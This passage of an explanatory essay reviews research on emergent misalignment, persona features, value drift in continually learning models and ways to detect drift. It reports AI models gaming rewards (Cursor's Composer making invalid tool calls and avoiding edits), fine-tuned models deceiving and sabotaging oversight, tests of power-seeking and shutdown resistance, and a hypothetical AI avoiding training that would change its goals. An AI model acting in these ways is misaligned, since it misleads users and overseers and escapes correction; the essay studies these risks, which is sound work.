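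The strongest feature, which the team named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many such characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the unpleasant characters more active, since they make bad answers more likely, and the model then shows their other behaviour too.

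Researchers trained a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before answering, by rewarding it for inaccurate answers. The model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in those thoughts. It had received only a score for each answer, with no examples of villainous behavior to copy, which suggests that it had already learned the persona before this training.

The ten features have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature increased factual errors. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code more often wrote about wanting control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

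Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search in four models with openly available weights. Of the 126 promising features they selected, 25 caused misalignment when added to the original model. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, while no fine-tuned version of that model went above 35%. But in the Llama and Qwen models, the best single feature caused less misalignment than the most damaging fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most produced average misalignment rates of 0.2% or less.

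Steering also reduced misalignment. Strengthening a feature connected with the assistant's own role cut the misalignment of a Llama model trained on bad medical advice from 23% to under 2%.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same pages left the models mostly coherent, but up to 10% of their answers were misaligned. The difference may come from the question-and-answer format or from the wording of machine-written text. Zhang and colleagues' chemistry answers were written by people, which is a reason to suspect the format.

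### Removing and adding a persona subspace

The studies of persona features looked for them by comparing models before and after harmful training, so the training could have shaped the features they found. Nadaf extracted persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such training. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

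Nadaf did this in four domains (medicine, finance, extreme sports and code) and found four main directions in each, out of a possible 5,120. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sets from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, whereas random sets would overlap by about 0.0008 (4/5,120). A similar procedure for writing style gave directions that only partly overlapped with the persona directions, so the persona directions reflected more than tone.

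To remove such a subspace from the activations *h*, let the columns of a matrix *U* be its directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Then replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*.

If there were only three activations and the subspace were the first axis, removing it would change (3, 2, 2) to (0, 2, 2). Nadaf removed the subspace this way at several layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. In other experiments, Nadaf removed it at other times or added it to the original model. Each row of the table has its own baseline.

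| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove from activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Remove from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.7% → 26.6% | not reported |
| Remove from activations only when the fine-tuned model answers | falls by about a third | almost no change |
| Add to the original model, at the highest usable dose | 0.0% → 45.4% | no misalignment |

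The model in the first row failed to learn the narrow task, which makes its apparent cure hard to interpret. Its score for giving the kind of bad advice in its training data fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf cannot tell whether the procedure removed something specific to misalignment or the model's entire capacity to portray a bad character. The scores for the narrow task and for broad misalignment come from the same judge's ratings, so the two results are not independent.

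Adding the subspace gives cleaner evidence. As the dose increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, and at least 98% of answers were coherent at every dose. The subspace behaves like a control point in activation space, since Nadaf could produce this behaviour without training the model to talk like a reckless adviser. But removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so there are probably other routes to the same behaviour.

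The second row seems puzzling at first. Nadaf stopped training from changing the weights in a way that would write directly along the persona directions, and it made no difference. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose training changes a layer's weights from *W* to *W* + Δ*W*, and changes to earlier layers turn its input from *z* into *z*′. The layer's output then changes by

Δ*Wz*′ + *W*(*z*′ − *z*).

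Nadaf's method removed the persona part only from the weight change Δ*W*. The original weights *W* can still produce output along the persona directions if their input changes, so training elsewhere in the network can activate the persona through existing connections.

Nadaf's three attempts to edit the weights after training did not work either. One edit subtracted the persona component from the fine-tuning update, but that component was only 0.3% of the update. Another cleared the persona directions from the weights that write to them. After that edit, injecting a small amount of the persona made misaligned answers more likely again, at the same dose as before. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions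 into weight directions, so a better method might still succeed.

Nadaf concludes that the evidence favours inference. The persona subspace exists before the harmful training, and adding it is enough to cause misalignment. In 69% of the groups of test prompts, the first training update for the insecure version also pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than that for the educational version, on identical code.

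That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the difference was only about 7% of the push that both versions shared, and a first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed further in the same direction than either did. After 375 steps, judges found misalignment in 1.8% to 5.2% of answers from the insecure-code models and 4.5% to 8.0% of answers from the educational ones. So the comparison that best supported the inference account in GPT-4o did not support it in this smaller model's answers. Nadaf acknowledges that a good deal of general drift remains unexplained.

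These results come from one model with 14 billion weights, fine-tuned by one method. They are good evidence that a persona subspace can control misaligned answers in that model, but weaker evidence about why narrow training activates that subspace.

### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested whether separately trained models become misaligned through the same parts. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked the attention heads by moving the output of one head at a time from a misaligned copy into the original model and measuring how far this shifted the activations towards misalignment. Three of the 368 ranked heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such match would be about one in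 a thousand.

The researchers then had each misaligned copy answer questions while they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with the outputs those heads would have had in the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads restored | With five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

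The answers were no less coherent, and scores on a 30-question mathematics test hardly changed. The effect is large for five heads, but the evidence comes from only nine questions and one training run per dataset. The three lists were also not fully independent, because Haseeb and Tahir used sample answers from the medical copy to find the direction of misalignment in all three.

As with ROME and causal tracing, the change may not be stored in the heads. Restoring a head's output cancels the effects of every earlier change that reaches it, so the altered weights could be in previous layers. The misaligned behaviour may depend on the heads only because they pass on the effects of those weights.

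### Smaller updates, broader effects

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, found that larger updates did less harm in Qwen2.5-32B. They trained it on the insecure code with low-rank updates of different ranks and with full fine-tuning, which lets every weight change freely. As the rank rose, the models answered more questions with code, so the last column of the table counts only coherent answers in prose.

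| Update | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | about 0.3% | at most 1.6% |

Their explanation is that a rank-one update has too little capacity to learn insecure code as a separate skill, so the easiest way to fit the data is to use a bad persona the model already has. With more capacity, training can teach the narrow skill without using the persona. In support of this, they found that pushing the activations towards the persona at the start of training reduced the error on insecure code. After full fine-tuning, the same push made almost no difference.

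How far the weights moved does not seem to explain the result. When Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty to full fine-tuning for moving the weights far from their original values, misalignment stayed at about 1% or less, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning to write insecure code.

The pattern is far from universal. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave few misaligned answers at any rank. The 32-billion-weight model still gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that some lessons are closer than others to a model's broadly misaligned behaviour, so learning them produces that behaviour however little the update is constrained. They had no good direct measure of this closeness,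 and they regard their explanation of the GPT-4o result as a hypothesis.

The same study has the best evidence on whether emergent misalignment is a failure of restraint, meaning that fine-tuning undoes the earlier training that taught the model to follow instructions and behave well. On this evidence, losing some of that training was not enough to make the models misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt measured how far each fine-tuned model had moved back towards the version from before that training. Models trained on secure and insecure code had moved back about equally, whether by low-rank or full fine-tuning, yet most of them gave hardly any misaligned answers. Only low-rank training on insecure code also moved the model towards the bad persona, and only that combination made it broadly misaligned.

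Another of their experiments suggests that the persona does not work like a simple switch. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, whereas steering in random directions slightly reduced them. The increase probably occurred because training compensated for the steering by strengthening the persona further, and the extra strength remained when the steering stopped. Nadaf's procedure sets the persona activity to zero regardless of the weights, so it gives training less to compensate for.

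Different datasets also don't produce exactly the same persona. After correcting for directions in which all activations tend to vary, Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine similarity of 0.27 between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice, and between 0.03 and 0.12 for the other pairs. Separate training runs on the same insecure code gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The models seem to have a set of loosely related bad personas.

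### How far the parallel with brain damage goes

As in the clinical cases, a limited cause has a broad effect on conduct, and the person or model remains fluent. In both, the change seems to draw on something that was already there. Mr B.'s stimulator did not supply any songs, and the persona subspace works in a model that has had no harmful training. Recovery can also be quick. Wang and colleagues cut the misalignment of their insecure-code model to 0.1% by training it on about 120 examples of secure code, much as the schoolteacher's urges faded after surgery.

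Each of these comparisons needs qualification. A tumour occupies a small area of the brain. The training data was narrow in subject, but most of the low-rank updates changed weight matrices throughout the network. The closest match to a focal injury is an experiment described by Wang and colleagues, in which another group produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one update to a single weight matrix.

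Misaligned answers seem fluent partly because judges do not count incoherent answers as misaligned. In Drake and Eberstadt's rank-one model, 21% of answers failed the coherence test. Still, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that even badly misaligned models mostly kept their scores on a broad test of knowledge. It seems fair to describe both the models and the patients as largely intact.

A more serious difference is that training, unlike a tumour, is directed, and most of these experiments used deliberately bad data. Random directions caused almost no misalignment in Nadaf's experiments or in those of Vetter and colleagues. Emergent misalignment therefore does not support the accident claim, that random noise has a fair chance of changing a network's goals. It gives the training claim some support, because developers often fine-tune models on narrow tasks, low-rank updates need fewer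 computing resources, and the upvoted chemistry answers did some harm without anyone intending it. But when Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on 13 harmful datasets and on harmless versions of the same data, the harmless versions caused almost no misalignment.

The effects are also uneven. Nadaf's misaligned model gave no bad answers to 25 of 83 groups of questions but answered some other groups badly nearly half the time. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions from the model's activations before the harmful training, so part of the pattern depends on the question and on what the model was already like. Domingues and colleagues scored models separately for eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in what they did wrong.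 A motive is supposed to guide behaviour across situations, so a tendency that appears for only some questions, or grows stronger inside a Python template, may be closer to a habit.

The greatest doubt is whether the answers reveal a goal at all. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed" and caution that their tests may not predict practical harm. When steered with the toxic persona, GPT-4o answered like a comic villain. Gemma 3, steered with its most harmful feature, proposed cruel plans and sometimes added that they were hypothetical. As with the emotion vectors, the model may only be playing a role. Fine-tuning may have changed which character the model plays by default, a lasting and possibly dangerous change, but a model can play a villain in conversation without pursuing the villain's aims.

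Some evidence of broad misalignment comes from outside conversation. The insecure-code models did markedly worse than the comparison models on a test of ethical choices in social situations, and they were more willing to deceive. Separately, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real programming tasks became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight, although they scored zero for misalignment on the usual questions about ruling the world. The standard questions can therefore miss harmful conduct as well as exaggerate it. A better test would apply the earlier standard for a goal, for example by blocking a misaligned model's first route to a harmful end to see whether it tries another.

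## Systems that keep learning after deployment

Researchers trained the misaligned models described above, froze their weights and then tested them, so anyone who repeats the tests next year will be testing the same models. A model with continual learning keeps updating its weights after deployment, so it may have changed by then. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk to researchers in the field, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, static base model.

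A network that keeps learning is also more like a brain than a frozen network is, because people go on learning after a brain injury. If a small weight change alters the network's goals, later updates might correct the change, leave it in place or make it worse.

### No final version to test

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Evaluators check that CodeBot refuses to write malware, and the developer releases it. Its weights then change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Some users are security professionals with a good reason to ask for malware, so they object when CodeBot refuses and are pleased when it complies. If training reinforces whatever pleases users, thousands of such exchanges will gradually make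 refusals rarer without anyone attacking the system, and the evaluators' results will no longer apply to the model in use.

Evaluators could retest CodeBot every week, but thorough tests are expensive. If CodeBot also learned from the test sessions, it might get better at passing tests without becoming safer.

A frozen model's behaviour has no effect on its weights, but when a system learns in use, its motives influence its actions, and the results of those actions become its next training data. Similarly, a person who dislikes parties and stays at home gets no practice at small talk, so the next party is no easier.

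### Weights or notes

Many assistants that seem to learn from their users only store text. A chatbot that remembers a user's name looks it up, and coding agents keep notes in files such as CLAUDE.md, which they read in later sessions. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described the weights of deployed models from Anthropic and OpenAI as fixed until the next release. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* counts stored notes as an early form of continual learning, because it defines the term to include any lasting update to a system in use. The inference from brain damage applies to the narrower sense, in which the weights must change.

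A stored note can still act somewhat like a motive. If a file contains an instruction to always choose the cheapest supplier, it will guide a purchasing agent in every session that loads the file. But anyone who can open the file can read and delete the instruction. Removing a tendency from the weights is much harder, and the Oxford article compares it to brain surgery.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and long prompts could replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Updating the weights during use often causes catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it gains new ones. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* expresses less confidence that notes will be enough, because language models perform badly when a prompt contains a lot of unfamiliar, interconnected material.

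The clearest example of a product that updates its weights from use is Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle can take as little as five hours. In a trial, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

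Composer's users still talk to a frozen version, but a new one replaces it after a few hours. Each new version can reach many users at once, whereas a brain injury affects one person.

Other examples are more limited. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that the company MVTec has added continual learning to its image-recognition software for factories. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a research prototype in which a model with 27 billion weights examined its own failures in mathematics and edited its weights. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points.

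### When behaviour shapes the training data

A model's behaviour can distort its own training, as has already happened with Cursor's model Composer. Composer often needs to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the call was invalid. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably have failed, because the discarded examples never received a bad reward.

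Made-up numbers show why this happened only on difficult tasks. If success earns +1, failure earns −1 and Composer succeeds one time in five, an honest attempt earns

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average. A broken call earned nothing, which is better than −0.6. On an easy task with a 90% success rate, an honest attempt earns +0.8, so a broken call is worse. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

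The second case was harder to notice. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking the user a question instead of writing any. Asking is often sensible, but the reward gave Composer no reason to ask less, and the share of replies that contained edits kept falling. Each question also left the next version with one fewer edit to learn from. Cursor's staff noticed the decline and changed the reward.

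Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain because they complain when the work does not get done. That is probably true of missing edits, but less so of flattery, which many users enjoy.

These tendencies may have been habits rather than motives, since Cursor did not test whether they appeared outside programming. But they show that a fault in the code that calculates the reward can change what a model tends to do without any damage to its weights.

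### Learned values and the source of reward

Asterisk's picture of the brain as two systems comes largely from Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety. In his account, the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and starts with almost no knowledge of the world. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution built it, and it supplies the rewards: pain is bad, food is good when you are hungry, and some kinds of company are pleasant.

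In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes distinguishes two learning processes. One improves a person's beliefs, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other adjusts desires to fit rewards, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again.

Byrnes argues in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem. He uses MuZero, a program that learns from rewards, as a comparison. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never start to care about justice. He also points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and aggression.

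Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. A commenter under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that much of morality comes from culture, since for most of history people lived among slaves and saw nothing wrong with slavery. Byrnes's model is therefore more secure as an account of hunger than of moral convictions.

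If the model is even roughly right, it matters a great deal whether an injury changes a learned value or the source of reward. Let *V* be how much a system values something and let *r* be the reward it receives from it. A simple learning rule is

*V* := *V* + 0.01(*r* − *V*).

Each update closes 1% of the gap between *V* and the reward *r*, so after *n* updates 0.99*ⁿ* of the original gap remains. Suppose both start at 0, and damage raises either *V* or *r* to 1 without changing the other.

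| Updates since the damage | *V* if damage changed *V* | *V* if damage changed *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The same learning rule repairs the system in one case and spreads the damage in the other. If *r* has changed, resetting *V* to 0 will not help for long, because learning will push *V* back up. Someone has to restore *r*, and even then *V* will take a few hundred updates to recover.

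The rule also suggests that if a stimulator worked only by changing the reward, the patient's new taste would fade gradually after the current stopped. Mr B. seems to have returned to his old tastes as soon as the stimulator's batteries ran down, so it probably did more than retrain them.

Later rewards correct a damaged value only if the system keeps receiving them. Suppose a brain injury makes a man expect to dislike mushrooms, though he would still enjoy eating them, so that *V* falls from 1 to −1 while *r* stays at 1. Each plate of mushrooms would move *V* back toward 1, but he no longer orders them, so *V* stays at −1. The opposite error corrects itself, because a man who wrongly expects to love mushrooms will eat some, and the low reward will reduce *V*.

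People sometimes deliberately avoid experiences that would change what they want. Byrnes has never smoked because he does not want to become addicted. An AI system that understood its own training might do the same. That would be welcome if its goals were good, but it would make bad goals very hard to correct.

In a product like Composer, reward comes from users' reactions and the code that scores them. Changing a few lines of that code doesn't immediately change the weights, but training then spreads the effects through them. A small change to the weights is more like a change to *V*, and later training may undo it. If a system developed the harmful persona of emergent misalignment, users' complaints might suppress it, but they would be much less likely to suppress a persona that told users what they wanted to hear.

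### How small steps add up

A single update may be too small to matter, but Composer can have more than a thousand releases in a year. Suppose each release moves the weights by one unit. If every step is in the same direction, 1,000 steps take the weights 1,000 units from where they started. Random steps in a network with billions of weights are almost at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, 1,000 of them therefore take the weights about √1,000, or 32, units from the start.

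Real training probably mixes consistent and random changes. Suppose each step has a consistent part of length 0.1 and a random part of length 0.995, for a total length of 1. After *n* steps, the consistent parts add up to 0.1*n* and the random parts to about 0.995√*n*.

| Releases | Time at one every five hours | Consistent drift | Random drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 days | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 10.0 | 9.9 |
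| 1,000 | 7 months | 100.0 | 31.5 |

A developer who looked only at the first two days would see mostly noise. By the seventh month, the consistent part of the change would be three times as large as the random part. Each release might also look almost identical to the one before, so the developer would have to compare each release with the original.

Consistent drift can level off. In the rule for *V*, the steps get smaller as *V* approaches *r*. A system that learns from its users should similarly settle into whatever behavior earns the most reward. Whether that behavior is good depends on the reward.

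### Drift during ordinary fine-tuning

Little public evidence exists about how the values of deployed systems drift, but researchers have measured the effects of training a model for a new task. For *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights on mathematics or programming. They compared each model with its original on 15 aspects of behaviour unrelated to either subject, which gave 60 scores in all. Some of these behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, concerned restraint, while others, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown, were closer to motives.

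Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions changed the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program marked the answers, changed them by 1.53 points. A statistical test found clear shifts in 18 of the 60 scores after supervised fine-tuning but in only 3 after reinforcement learning, all in the same model.

After supervised fine-tuning, 28 scores improved and 30 deteriorated, with changes ranging from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. This near-even split does not mean that each score drifts at random. In one model, the instruction-following score had fallen by 7.4 points at the first check and by 11.8 at the end. Flattery increased early in one run and then partly declined. Even when behaviour recovered in this way, the model's activations kept moving further from their original pattern.

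The reinforcement learning runs used fewer and smaller steps and included a mild penalty for moving away from the original model, so part of their advantage may come from these differences rather than from the method itself. The result may also not apply to Composer, because a program can check a sum much more reliably than it can check whether a user got good advice.

Elcock and colleagues also added a penalty of this kind to supervised fine-tuning. The training program then minimises

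error on the task + β × KL divergence from the original model,

where a larger β holds the model closer to its old answers. In two of the models, the average shift was 4.68 points without the penalty and 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points when β was 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The strongest penalty therefore halved the drift, but it also reduced some of the improvements.

The models were small, and the researchers ran each version of the training only once. They measured power-seeking and resistance to shutdown with two-choice questions, so a shift could reflect a new way of answering such questions rather than a new motive.

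### Choosing what to learn from

Developers can also try to limit drift by leaving out the training examples that cause most of it. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculated the length of each example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example would push on the weights. Within each batch, they discarded examples on which the model's error was unusually high or low, then kept the 20% of the batch whose gradients were closest to the median length.

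Researchers trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each dataset, they gave each model 520 harmful requests. The table shows the average share of these requests that the models answered harmfully.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
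| Randomly chosen examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Gradient filter | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

With the filter, average scores on the new tasks rose by about two points in Qwen2.5 and four in Qwen3, and hardly changed in Llama. But the method needs 51% more computation.

Many of the examples with the longest gradients were questions with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for examples with mid-length gradients. Their content was not especially harmful. A model trained to give full, polite replies needs a large weight update to answer in one word. Bach and colleagues suggest that such updates partly reverse safety training. In support of this, training on these examples made the models' answers more like those of the versions from before safety training. Shortening the long gradients helped Qwen2.5 much less than removing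 the examples did.

The KL penalty did little here, although it halved the drift in the other study. It may have been too weak, since Elcock and colleagues also saw little benefit from their weakest penalty. Alternatively, a penalty calculated on the training texts may not control what the model does with very different texts, such as harmful requests.

Researchers have many other ways to prevent forgetting. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the traditional ones into three families: mixing in old examples, restricting changes to weights that old tasks need, and adding new parts to the network while freezing the old ones. These methods do not automatically protect safety. For example, one that restricts changes to important weights cut harmful answers to 17.4% in Qwen2.5, but only to 40.2% in Llama.

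All the figures for the gradient filter concern harmful requests, so they show only that it helps to preserve a restraint.

### The cost of freezing values

A developer could avoid this kind of drift by never updating the weights, but that would preserve the model's faults too. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that if a system misbehaves in a situation nobody foresaw, continual learning could let its developer correct it quickly. The insecure-code model recovered after about 120 examples of secure code, which suggests that such repairs can be easy. However, a system that is good at learning new tasks may not be good at learning better values.

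Byrnes describes a dilemma for a future AI system that learns its desires from rewards, as he thinks people do. If it learns for too long, its desires may fit the reward too closely. For example, if the reward includes good feedback from people, the system might kidnap their families to make sure they give it. The obvious remedy is to stop updating its desires before that happens.

But stopping the learning also causes problems. The system keeps whatever desires it has at the time, and these may depend on accidents such as the order of its training. Byrnes considers it a bigger problem that desires such as "promote human flourishing" rest on vague concepts, which the system will have to apply to technologies and ways of life that do not exist yet. A person who meets an unfamiliar case can consult their feelings about it, which come from the same source as their original values. A system with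 frozen desires would have nothing comparable to consult, so it might apply the old concept in a way that almost everyone would find appalling.

The commenter who stressed culture doubts that the problem is so severe, because models such as Claude can already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral questions. Replying to a similar objection, Byrnes argues that these questions are less unfamiliar than they seem, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

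He thinks human compassion may point to a compromise, in which the brain freezes some of its values some of the time. On his account, people learn to recognise and care about others' feelings when those others are physically present, and this learning pauses when nobody is there. That would explain why most people do not gradually learn to cheat their absent friends, even though they could often get away with it.

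Byrnes's proposal seems hard to apply to a language model because it assumes that beliefs and desires are stored separately, so that a developer can stop one kind of learning and continue the other. In a language model the same weights hold both, so freezing them to protect the model's values would also stop it learning new facts. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests building models with stable parts for safety and changeable parts for everything else, but admits that nobody has fully developed the idea.

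## Detecting a change in motives

A developer who lets a model keep learning needs a way to detect motivational drift, a change over time in what the model tends to pursue or refuse. The developer can look for drift in the model's weights, its answers to test questions, its activations, and its description of itself.

### An alarm on the weights

The easiest check is to subtract the old weights from the new ones and measure the length of the difference. This needs no test questions, and if the length is above zero, the model has changed. But only someone with the weights can do it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

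The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect on motives, because a small change along a behaviour's gradient can matter more than a large one at right angles to it. Qwen2.5-14B seems to be especially sensitive to changes along its persona directions. When Nadaf moved the weights along them, a loss that tracked the model's behaviour rose with the square of the distance, about seven times as steeply as it did along random directions. A move along the persona directions can therefore have the same effect on that loss as a random move about 2.6 (√7) times as long. An alarm that measures the size of weight changes and is set to ignore ordinary noise could easily miss such a move.

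Nadaf's results are also discouraging for measuring how well a weight change lines up with the gradient of misaligned answers. A first training step on harmless chat lined up better than one on insecure code (a cosine of 0.023 against 0.019), and the complete updates of three models that had become misaligned lined up less well than either. Any threshold low enough to flag the misaligned models would also have flagged the harmless chat. Kaplan mentions preliminary evidence from Fierro and Roger (2026) that emergent misalignment can be detected in the changed weights, so a better measure of direction may exist.

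### How many answers a test needs

The obvious alternative is to question the model before and after an update and have another model judge the answers. Kaplan gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If a service answers a million questions a day, 5,000 more of them would get bad answers. But a test with 1,000 answers from each version would be expected to find only 4 bad answers before the update and 9 after, and a difference that small could be due to chance because a model's answers vary each time.

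For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent answers needed from each version is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size (80% power). In the example,

*n* = 7.84 × 0.0129 / 0.000025 ≈ 4,000.

With 1,000 answers from each version, the chance of detecting the change is less than 30%.

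If a tester asks each question in *m* wordings and the answers to one question have a correlation of ρ, the test needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many answers as it would if they were independent. With six wordings and a correlation of 0.4, it needs three times as many, or about 12,000. Kaplan's data showed increases of up to threefold. The best-known test for emergent misalignment has only eight questions, so even thousands of answers cover only eight independent questions.

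The judge's mistakes also raise the number of answers needed. Suppose the judge misses one bad answer in five and marks one good answer in a hundred as bad. The measured rates will then be about 1.3% and 1.7%, and the test needs about 15,000 independent answers from each version. The judge's errors make a real change harder to detect even if they are the same before and after the update. Kaplan points out that such errors cancel, which is true when nothing has changed, since both versions get the same wrong score.

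### An instrument for disposition drift

Kaplan's instrument tests for larger changes, with questions that are more likely to reveal them. It measures "disposition", which covers restraints as well as motives. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, test whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task does not require. Another thirty test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and a further 35 are harmful requests. A separate language model sorts the answers into categories, and drift is the change in the percentage of answers that count as aligned.

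Kaplan first checked that the instrument detects no change when nothing has changed. Each of 40 versions and settings answered every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

To calibrate the instrument, Kaplan produced drift of known strength. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He compared each result with the same model fine-tuned on correct answers only, so that the general effects of fine-tuning would not count as drift. He tested Qwen both with and without written reasoning before its answers. The last column of the table gives the shift in Qwen's activations along a direction for power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift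 when all the answers were harmful.

| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest drift (Qwen, reasoning on) | Self-interest drift (Qwen, reasoning off) | Self-interest drift (Llama) | Internal power-seeking reading (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
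| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

The instrument could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on. Answers varied more in Qwen with reasoning off and in Llama, where the smallest drift it could reliably detect was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving any of these limits would take four times as many questions.

The most important result is in the 75% row, where the model with reasoning on looked the same as one trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless dots seemed to reduce the drift slightly.

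Only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer, so the aligned answers were apparently not concealing misaligned reasoning. Kaplan suggests two possible explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without it. Alternatively, reasoning may allow the original safety training to influence the answer again, somewhat as restraint works in a person. Under either explanation, a customer who turns reasoning off to save money may be using the model in a mode that nobody has tested.

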